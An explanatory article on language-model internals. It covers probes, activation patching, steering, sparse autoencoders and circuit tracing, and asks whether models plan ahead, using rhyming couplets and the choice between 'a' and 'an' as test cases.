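# Plans, topics and semantic coordinates inside language models, and why they may stay out of reach from outside

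## What happens inside a language model before it emits a word

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives every possible next piece of text a probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by picking a piece, adding it to the text and running the model again. Most of the computation happens before each pick, in long lists of numbers that the user never sees. Researchers who have studied these numbers report three kinds of structure: plans for text the model has not yet written, a record of what the text is about and where its subject changes, and geometric arrangements in which related meanings lie in order, much like towns on a map. The evidence for these structures is uneven, and it is unclear who outside the model could get access to them.

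In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models finish rhyming couplets. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A good second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The model has to come up with a rhyme for "fright" somewhere between the line break and the last word.

### Tokens and vectors

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary size of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The cuts don't always fall where a reader would expect. In Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, the comma after "fright" and the line break form a single token, while in Google's Gemma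 3 they are separate tokens. "Fright" is therefore one place before the line break in Qwen3 and Llama 3 but two places before it in Gemma 3, and anyone comparing the models has to allow for this difference.

A lookup table then swaps each token's number for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B, 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. (The last figure in each model's name is its count of weights, in billions; weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) At this stage the vector for "fright" is the same in a poem as in a police report, because the model adds information about context, such as the word's place at the end of a line of verse, only later.

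### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models use one design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. It sends the vectors through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to the vector already there, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in essentially this form:

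h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ), the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, is called the hidden state, or activation. It belongs to a running sum called the residual stream.

The residual-stream picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They treat the stream as a channel through which layers communicate. Whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and any layer in between can read it. They also point out that rotating the whole space of hidden states, and adjusting the matrices around it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 2,000th number in a hidden state to mean anything by itself. A direction, which is a fixed combination of many of the numbers, can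 carry a meaning, and this is why interpretability researchers talk about directions so much. Many signals also have to share the stream's few thousand numbers, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions.

Attention is the only route by which the second line can come to depend on the word "fright". Each attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head does the following:

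1. From the hidden state at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors.
2. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position it may read, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one.
3. It takes the average of the values under those weights, converts it back to full length, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

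The keys and queries determine which positions an attention head reads from, and the values determine what it retrieves. Ma and Rui found a head in layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B that puts about 0.99 of its attention weight on "fright" at the line break.

There is one restriction, and a lot follows from it. A position can read itself and earlier positions, never later ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) draws the consequence that only the last position of a prompt has access to all of it. In the couplet, the position of "fright" has the rhyme word but no sign yet that the line ends there. The line break is the first position with both facts available, so it is a natural place to look for a rhyme in preparation. (A natural place to look is all it is, so far.)

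Stacking layers also lets a model work in steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the prompt with "Austin". Although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, they found activity inside the model that represented Texas, between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the chain of computation. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

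### From the last hidden state to one token

After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the output matrix W, also known as the unembedding matrix. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and the product is a score for every token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

(In practice the model rescales h just before this step.) Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) stresses that each component's contribution to the stream is one term in a sum, so one can also ask how much a particular head or feed-forward block directly raised or lowered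 a token's score.

Sampling then draws a token at random from those probabilities, usually with some adjustments. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.6, the same three tokens would get 82%, 15% and 3%, so the draw would favour the most likely one more. The Qwen3 page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, recommends 0.6 when the model reasons at length. It also recommends restricting the draw to the 20 most likely tokens and to the smallest group that makes up 95% of the probability, and it warns against always taking the top token.

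If the draw gives "and", only that token leaves the model. The probabilities of the other candidates are lost unless whoever runs the model records them, and the thousands of numbers in the hidden state stay inside the model too. A choice among 151,669 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information.

### What the model carries forward

The model now adds "And" to the text, gives it its own vector, and passes that vector up through the layers to produce the next token. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, so the model goes through this process about eight times before it reaches the rhyme word.

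At every round, attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier positions. These don't depend on the new token, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 64 layers for Qwen3-32B, each with 8 sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers in every key and every value, the cache holds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token. At the usual 16 bits per number, that comes to 256 KiB, or about two million bits, per token, while identifying the token takes 17 bits.

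The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, measured 512 KiB per token in the original LLaMA 7B and 56 KiB in Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because heads in the newer model share their keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports about 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that compresses its keys and values, against 516 KB for Llama-3.1-405B. Some recent models no longer keep a full cache in most of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026), 48 of 64 layers use linear attention, which combines past tokens into a running state of fixed size, and only 16 keep a separate entry for every token.

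Anyone with the weights and the full sequence of tokens can recompute the cache, apart from rounding. In that sense, the cache contains no fact about the text that the text doesn't already settle, so the difference between two million bits and 17 doesn't measure secret information. The cache stores the results of computation already done on each token, across dozens of layers and in the context of everything before it.

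*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this finished work can matter. The researchers gave models a list of facts followed by updates. One history has Mike Mignola of Dark Horse Comics as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. Then they blocked all access to the original record of the creator and asked who employed the creator before the update. Qwen3-32B still answered 82% of such questions correctly, against 97% with nothing blocked. Accuracy fell to 45% when they recomputed the cache entries for all the later text with the old record hidden from those entries too. The available text and its positions were the same in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the later entries had been computed with the old record visible. Two smaller models showed drops of 20 and 41 points.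 So a token's cached state can hold usable information about other tokens that nobody could guess from the token's identity.

### Why next-token training might reward looking further ahead

None of this says that a model *would* prepare at the line break for a word eight tokens away. Its training seems to point the other way. In pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of existing text (36 trillion tokens for Qwen3) and at each position predicts the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard loss, the number that training pushes down:

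loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The training loss is the average, over T positions, of the negative log probability the model gave the true next token. At the line break that token is "and", so a model that predicts "and" well has a low loss there, whether or not it has computed anything about "night".

However, the positions are connected. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain how this affects training. Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The prediction of "night" depends, through attention, on hidden states at the line break, so the gradient of the loss at "night" runs back through attention to the computation at the line break. The total gradient is a sum, over pairs of positions i and j with j at or after i, of the effect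 that the computation at i has on the loss at j. The terms where j is later than i train the computation at i to help with later predictions.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model's hidden state at one position could come to contain information useful for later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help later, without any special preparation. They tested this by training "myopic" models, removing the terms for later positions from the gradient.

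The difference was large on an artificial task where the input was a series of random numbers and the target was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing each number's sine as it arrives doesn't help with the current answer but makes later answers easy. Ordinary training brought the error below 0.1 in every version of the task, while myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

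On real text the effect was small. A GPT-2 model (OpenAI's 2019 design, here with 124 million weights) reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could read nothing from earlier positions scored 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by about 2, and pre-caching lowered it by a further 0.12. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of the gain at that scale, though the benefit of pre-caching grew with size up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion weights. I wouldn't assume the 0.12 holds for current models, which are far larger. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation to help.

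In pretraining the text is already fixed, so the model gets no credit for choosing words that make later ones easier to predict. But human poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so a model that has a good guess at the rhyme word can better predict the words leading up to it. Even training that rewarded only next-token prediction would therefore reward that guess. After pretraining, Qwen3 models also go through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, so its earlier word choices affect the score. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states carry information about tokens further ahead when the task demands it, and mostly about the next token when local grammar is enough.

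### Who can get at it

At the line break after "fright", a hidden state might hold a plan, such as the word "night" or the sound the next line has to end on. It might hold topic structure, such as the fact that the poem is about fear. It might also place "fright" on a scale from unease to terror, and that scale would be a semantic coordinate.

Someone with the model's weights can run the couplet again and record every hidden state, train a simple classifier to read those states, or change them and see what happens to the second line. A reader who has only the couplet is limited to its tokens and what they can infer from them. An external scheduler, a program outside the model that decides what it generates, when, and in which parallel stream, may be in the same position as that reader. The argument that plans, topics and coordinates are beyond the scheduler's reach depends on how much about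 them can be inferred from the tokens.

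## Decodable, used, or neither: what counts as evidence

Suppose someone reports that the hidden state at the line break after "fright" contains the rhyme of the next line. This could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. It could mean that the rhyme is decodable, so that a program can predict it from the hidden state. It could mean that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the next line. Or it could mean that the model uses the information *as a rhyme*, which is a claim about what the information stands for. A model tested only on words like "night" and "light" might be matching the letters "-ight" rather than the sound, and it would take words like "weight" and "bite" to tell the difference. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that past work on planning inside language models mostly stopped at decoding.

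### Linear probes

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and gives each candidate label a probability:

p = softmax(W h + b)

W has one row per label and b has one number per label. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the language model alone.

Suppose four couplets each have a hidden state of two numbers. Two couplets rhyme on "-ight" and have the states (2, 0) and (3, 1). The other two rhyme on "-ay" and have the states (0, 2) and (1, 3). If the row of W for "-ight" is (1, 0), the row for "-ay" is (0, 1), and b is zero, the state (2, 0) scores 2 for "-ight" and 0 for "-ay". Softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12%. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability of the correct label. For this state it is 0.13, but it would be 2.13 if the correct label were "-ay". Doubling every number in W raises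 the 88% to 98%, so training moves W in that direction. The border between the labels stays on the line where the two numbers are equal, and a linear probe can only draw straight borders.

Real hidden states are much longer. One in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers, and Ma and Rui trained their probes on only 1,000 couplets. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Only accuracy on held-out data counts as evidence, so Ma and Rui held out 200 couplets. They also compared probes on ordinary text with guesses based on token frequencies alone, because a few tokens are so common that guessing them every time is often right. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than those guesses.

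Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a harder check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the made-up tags. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

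A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two scored about the same on real tags, but the more flexible probe had a selectivity (the gap between its two scores) of only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear one.

Researchers still use such controls and tailor them to the shortcut that concerns them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could predict success just by detecting which position a state came from. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

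*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because random tags make a task unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation gives the best possible performance. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially on a model with random weights, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Low selectivity is a good reason for suspicion, but selectivity doesn't measure how much a state encodes.

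The logit lens needs no training, so it can't memorise labels. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's own output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the assumption can fail. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, gave interpretable results on the same states.

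### What a good score can hide

Hanna and Ameisen offer a hypothetical counterexample, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict "12", the token three steps later, from the hidden state at "6". But the model only has to add two to the latest number each time, so it doesn't need to represent 12 yet. The probe can succeed by learning the mapping from 6 to 12 itself.

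An attention head at the line break may copy information from "fright" simply because heads often attend to earlier words from line ends. The state there would then contain the rhyme even if no later computation used it. Ma and Rui raise this objection to their own probing results. Probes can also find a property that the model's training task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose task required a linguistic property with models whose task didn't, and probes scored about the same on both.

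A probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B a prompt describing a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, each leading through named states to rewards. The model answered with one letter, and Sion tested whether the hidden state just before that answer contained the second state along the branch the model rejected. Sion gives three readings of a positive result. The hidden state may encode the relations laid out in the prompt, the model may have worked out the consequences of the other move while deciding, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer from something else. All three can be true at once, and the probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

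In one version of the experiment, a probe found the rejected state in both graphs of a related pair 69% of the time. But each graph had only two states at that depth, one per branch, so identifying the state on the chosen branch also identifies the rejected one. A control that identified the rejected state this way scored 82%.

Sion contrasts this question with work on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. A probe with one hidden layer could recover whether each square was black, white or empty with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.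 But the moves already played completely determine the current board, and a model can represent that board without representing any that would follow from moves it might make. A claim about planning needs evidence that the model represents those future boards.

### What a bad score can hide

Othello is also the best-known case of a probe missing something that was there. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, whose error never fell below 20%, only a little better than on the random network. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

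The labels mattered so much because a linear probe can't get from ownership to colour. A disc is black if it is mine and I play black, or if it is yours and I play white, and no straight border separates those two cases from their opposites. The information had been there all along, but as ownership, so calling the model's variable "colour" would have been slightly wrong.

Sion's first probe failed in a more ordinary way. In a preregistered test, it found the rejected state in both graphs of a pair 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only some features of the text and the model's choice. The probe also couldn't reliably read out labels printed in the prompt, so it was too weak to show whether the state was represented.

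Failure to decode therefore doesn't show absence. But that argument alone could defend any claim about hidden structure against any result, so a negative result needs a positive control, which is something known to be present that the same probe can find. Sion's final design had one. It also used pairs of graphs that differed only in the continuation of the rejected branch, so the probe couldn't guess by elimination. The probe now picked the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 89% of the time, but it scored only 52% on the rejected continuation, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 70% on the rejected continuation when the prompt put the changed lines earlier, so that the hidden states at the candidates' names could differ too. The negative result carries some weight, but only for this kind of probe and this prompt layout.

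### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a model uses something, researchers have to change it. Activation patching is the most direct way. For the couplet it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a first line that ends in a different rhyme, say "day", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the "fright" line, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one.
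3. Let the model write the second line, and count how often it now rhymes with "day".

Ma and Rui made this replacement at the line break. It often changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but hardly ever did in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although probes at the line break had done well in all three. As a positive control, the same replacement at the rhyme word itself did change the rhyme in Qwen and Llama. However, "fright" is still in the text for later positions to read, so the copy at the line break could be a backup that the model would use if the original were missing.

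Steering adds a vector instead of swapping a state. A common choice is a difference of means:

h′ = h + α × (average "-ight" state − average "-ay" state)

In the two-number example, the averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5), so the difference is (2, −2). With α = 1, the "-ay" state (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), which is one of the original "-ight" states. With α = 3, it becomes (6, −4), which is unlike anything in the data. Across the three models, Ma and Rui found the same pattern with steering as with patching, but steering needed far more data.

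Nanda and colleagues used the directions their probe had found to steer the Othello model toward an altered board. The model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors against that board's legal moves without steering, and 0.10 with it. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state. The board state isn't the whole mechanism, though, since late in the game the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board.

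States like (6, −4) are a general worry. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even modest edits can produce them. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first number from (r, 0) with the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc. The paper also reports such shifts in practice with several standard methods, including mean differences. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and so produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

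In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models that were inactive on every test prompt, then checked which interventions activated them. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping states along it gives the desired answer, performed worst. On a pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes came mostly through planted pathways that pushed individual units out of their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a restricted version of the search relied on it for about 30% of its successes on one grammar task. Plain patching therefore looks safer than an optimised search, although their test often misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

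Ablation deletes part of a model's representation and measures how much performance drops. A small drop in accuracy after deleting the direction a probe has found doesn't show that the model didn't need the property, though it is commonly taken to. Jiang (2026) explains why in *Refit the Probe*. If a model stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second without loss. In Jiang's experiments on small models, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with under 0.03 for random deletions of the same size. Some of these representations had appeared unused when only one direction was deleted.

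### Features and circuits

Probes and steering vectors find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels, by learning to rebuild hidden states from a long list of features that are mostly zero:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|z|

Here z holds the feature activations, ĥ is the rebuilt state, and f is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The last term penalizes active features, so each state uses few of them. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output, so its features describe a step of computation.

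Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then set it to zero or multiply it and see what changes. Any large disturbance can damage a model's output, so they should compare the effect with that of changing random features. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, zeroing random features occasionally hurt the model's choice between "a" and "an", but multiplying them never improved it, whereas multiplying the features for the upcoming noun did.

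An autoencoder feature can have a sensible name and pass the standard tests, yet may still not be a unit the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states from 3,200 known directions. Their autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. On real models, autoencoders with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits.

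One concept can also be spread across several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature that was active on words starting with S but inactive on "short". A separate "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter, because training favors fewer active features. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the measured rates depend on thresholds set by hand. Anyone who zeroed the "starts with S" feature on "short" would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and their automatic search for rhyme features missed a fair number.

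Feature circuits join these pieces into an account of a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, describes a method that replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders and graphs how input tokens, features and output scores affect one another. The "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" came from such a graph. Hanna and Ameisen note that the effects in the graph are exact only if the attention patterns and the rescaling inside each layer stay fixed. For the couplet, a graph could show rhyme information moving from "fright" to a later position, but not why a head attended to "fright". The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct and have no interpretation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. The package *circuit-tracer* therefore lets researchers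 set features to chosen values in the model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

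## What it means for a model to plan

Once a model has read "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", its hidden state may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. Whether the model has planned the word depends on the definition of planning, and researchers have used at least four.

### Four definitions

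Under the loosest definition, decodability, a model plans some later text if a probe can predict that text, or a property of it, from the hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen reran one study of this kind. In some models, probes could often predict which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story, but swapping in the final hidden states of another prompt produced that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. Recent authors use the word "plan" more carefully. Ma and Rui call decodable information about later text "planning-compatible". Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, could decode the types of at least four upcoming events in a story, but predictions from hidden states beat predictions from the text so far only for the next event.

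Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation of a token or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output that token or concept, somewhere after the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to output a context that licenses the token or concept, meaning words that it properly fits.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little differently. Forward planning means creating representations that encode properties of a later "goal" token, and backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. The paper brings in causation only when defining *successful* planning, in which the representations must help cause the goal token and the tokens in between must make it more likely. Likelihood is easier to measure than licensing, which Hanna and Ameisen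 admit is hard to quantify. The paper also calls planning implicit if it happens in the activations and explicit if the model writes its plan out.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a procedure for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Call the token the model is about to write y(n), and some later token y(m). A feature has to pass two tests:

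1. **Future-token encoding.** Multiply the feature's direction by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. The later token y(m) must be among the top-scoring tokens.
2. **Precursor influence.** Subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at an earlier position and let the model continue. The next token y(n) must change, at least one token between y(n) and y(m) must change, and y(m) must disappear from the output.

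A feature counts as improvisation if it encodes a later token, y(m), but affects the output only just before y(m) appears. The label is "neither" if the feature encodes no later token, and "can't say" if y(m) was already in the prompt or the edit turned the output into nonsense.

### Testing the definitions on "Austin"

Hanna and Ameisen offer the Texas sentence as a thought experiment. Assuming the early "Austin" representation exists and does help cause the later word, the definitions give these verdicts:

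| Definition | Is "Austin" planned at "Texas"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Yes | A probe can read "Austin" from the state, or learn to get from "Texas" to "Austin" itself |
| Hanna and Ameisen | No | The representation causes "Austin", but probably not "is" |
| Maar and colleagues | Forward only | The model doesn't use the representation to choose "is" |
| Nainani and colleagues | No | Subtracting the feature should leave "is" in place |

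Anyone can predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without knowing the capital. But "is" makes "Austin" more likely than "has" would, so a test that only checked whether the words in between lead up to the goal would wrongly count this as backward planning. The test would also have to check whether a representation of "Austin" caused the model to choose "is", which it didn't here.

The example also exposes two gaps in Nainani and colleagues' scheme. The "Austin" feature encodes a later token, so it can't be classed as "neither", but it already matters at "Texas", so it isn't improvisation as they describe it. Their second test requires a change in some token between y(n) and y(m), but no token lies between them if "is" is y(n) and "Austin" is y(m). Read literally, the test could never detect a plan for the word right after the next one, although they say their criteria work at any distance.

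### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

These definitions concern what a representation does in a trained model. Wu and colleagues had earlier asked why training produces such representations. They distinguished pre-caching, in which the model computes features that are useful only for predicting later tokens, from breadcrumbs, in which features computed to predict the next token also help predict later ones.

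Pre-caching and planning can each occur without the other. If "Austin" doesn't help to predict "is", computing it at "Texas" could be pre-caching, but it would not meet the test for backward planning. If a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an accountant", that representation helps predict "an", the next token, so it could arise without pre-caching. The small benefit of pre-caching that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence against planning in the newer sense.

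They also checked whether preparing for later tokens makes the model worse at predicting the next one. They froze a normally trained GPT-2, then trained a second model to read its past hidden states and predict only the next token. The second model's loss was 3.26, against 3.28 for the original, so preparing for later tokens did very little harm.

A seemingly useless representation can also arise in a third way, which *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training leads those weights to compute something useful at one position, they may also compute it at other positions where it isn't useful.

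One of their toy tasks begins with random tokens and continues with whichever token has been most frequent. Keeping track of the most frequent token doesn't help during the random part, but ordinary models do it anyway. The representation of that token was weakest when the researchers both blocked pre-caching and gave the two parts separate weights. Undoing either change strengthened it.

They then traced the training of a model on Othello moves, looking at board squares that did not affect the next legal move. Their measure of how much each source of training signal contributed had a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. An early representation of "Austin" could likewise be a by-product of weights that look up capitals where they are needed.

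### The article before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" can test backward planning in English, because a writer has to make it before writing the noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen built 458 such prompts from descriptions of professions and everyday objects. Before each prompt, they put a completed example, such as a sentence about a therapist, to show the model the pattern.

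Of these prompts, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so recall is reported separately for each article, as the share of prompts needing that article for which the model chose it. All the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, had recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models scored zero because they always wrote "a". The 4B model did better and the 8B model better still, but only the 14B model exceeded 0.8.

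Feature circuits suggested how the 14B model does it. At "is", before any article, features for "accountant" are active. They feed into features that promote saying "an", and these raise the score of "an". To test this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten top texts. They then made two changes:

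- **Ablation.** On prompts where the model had chosen correctly, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell on "an" prompts, and hardly changed on "a" prompts.
- **Amplification.** On prompts where the model had failed, they multiplied the planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models. Again there was almost no effect on "a" prompts.

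The asymmetry makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an" instead. The asymmetry also means the experiment gives little reason to say that a model plans when it writes "a therapist".

The 4B and 8B models seem to have much of the mechanism for planning. When they got an "an" prompt wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got one right. The smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14B model had many in both cases. So the mid-sized models fail at least partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough in time.

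Most of the planning features' effect on the output passes through the model's other features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which blocks every indirect effect. Ablating the planning features then did much less harm, and amplifying them hurt about as often as it helped. These results count against an explanation without planning, in which the direction for "accountant" might resemble the output matrix's row for "an" because the two words often occur together. Activating "accountant" would then directly raise the score of "an".

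### Is "an accountant" just one unit?

Another deflationary reading is that the model has stored "an accountant" as a single phrase spanning several tokens, so it could start the phrase without choosing an article to suit the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should continue with "is 1", so the correct verb depends on a number the model hasn't written yet. "Is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a stored unit. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed on prompts that needed "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models of 8B and above were perfect. Ablating and amplifying the features for the answer again changed the choice of "is".

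When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing text like "there are 1 dog", so their failures weren't arithmetic errors. The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the wrong verb, even though this made the sum wrong, so agreement evidently affects their output more than arithmetic does.

The reply is a good one, though "there is 1" is not a rare string either. Made-up words provide a stronger test. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies how models choose between forms of a word, such as "a" and "an", that depend on a neighbouring sound. Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on the starting vectors of tokens whose spelling and sound agree, like "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It got 41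 of 41 right in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1B. After they removed the classifier's direction from the vectors, new classifiers did no better than chance.

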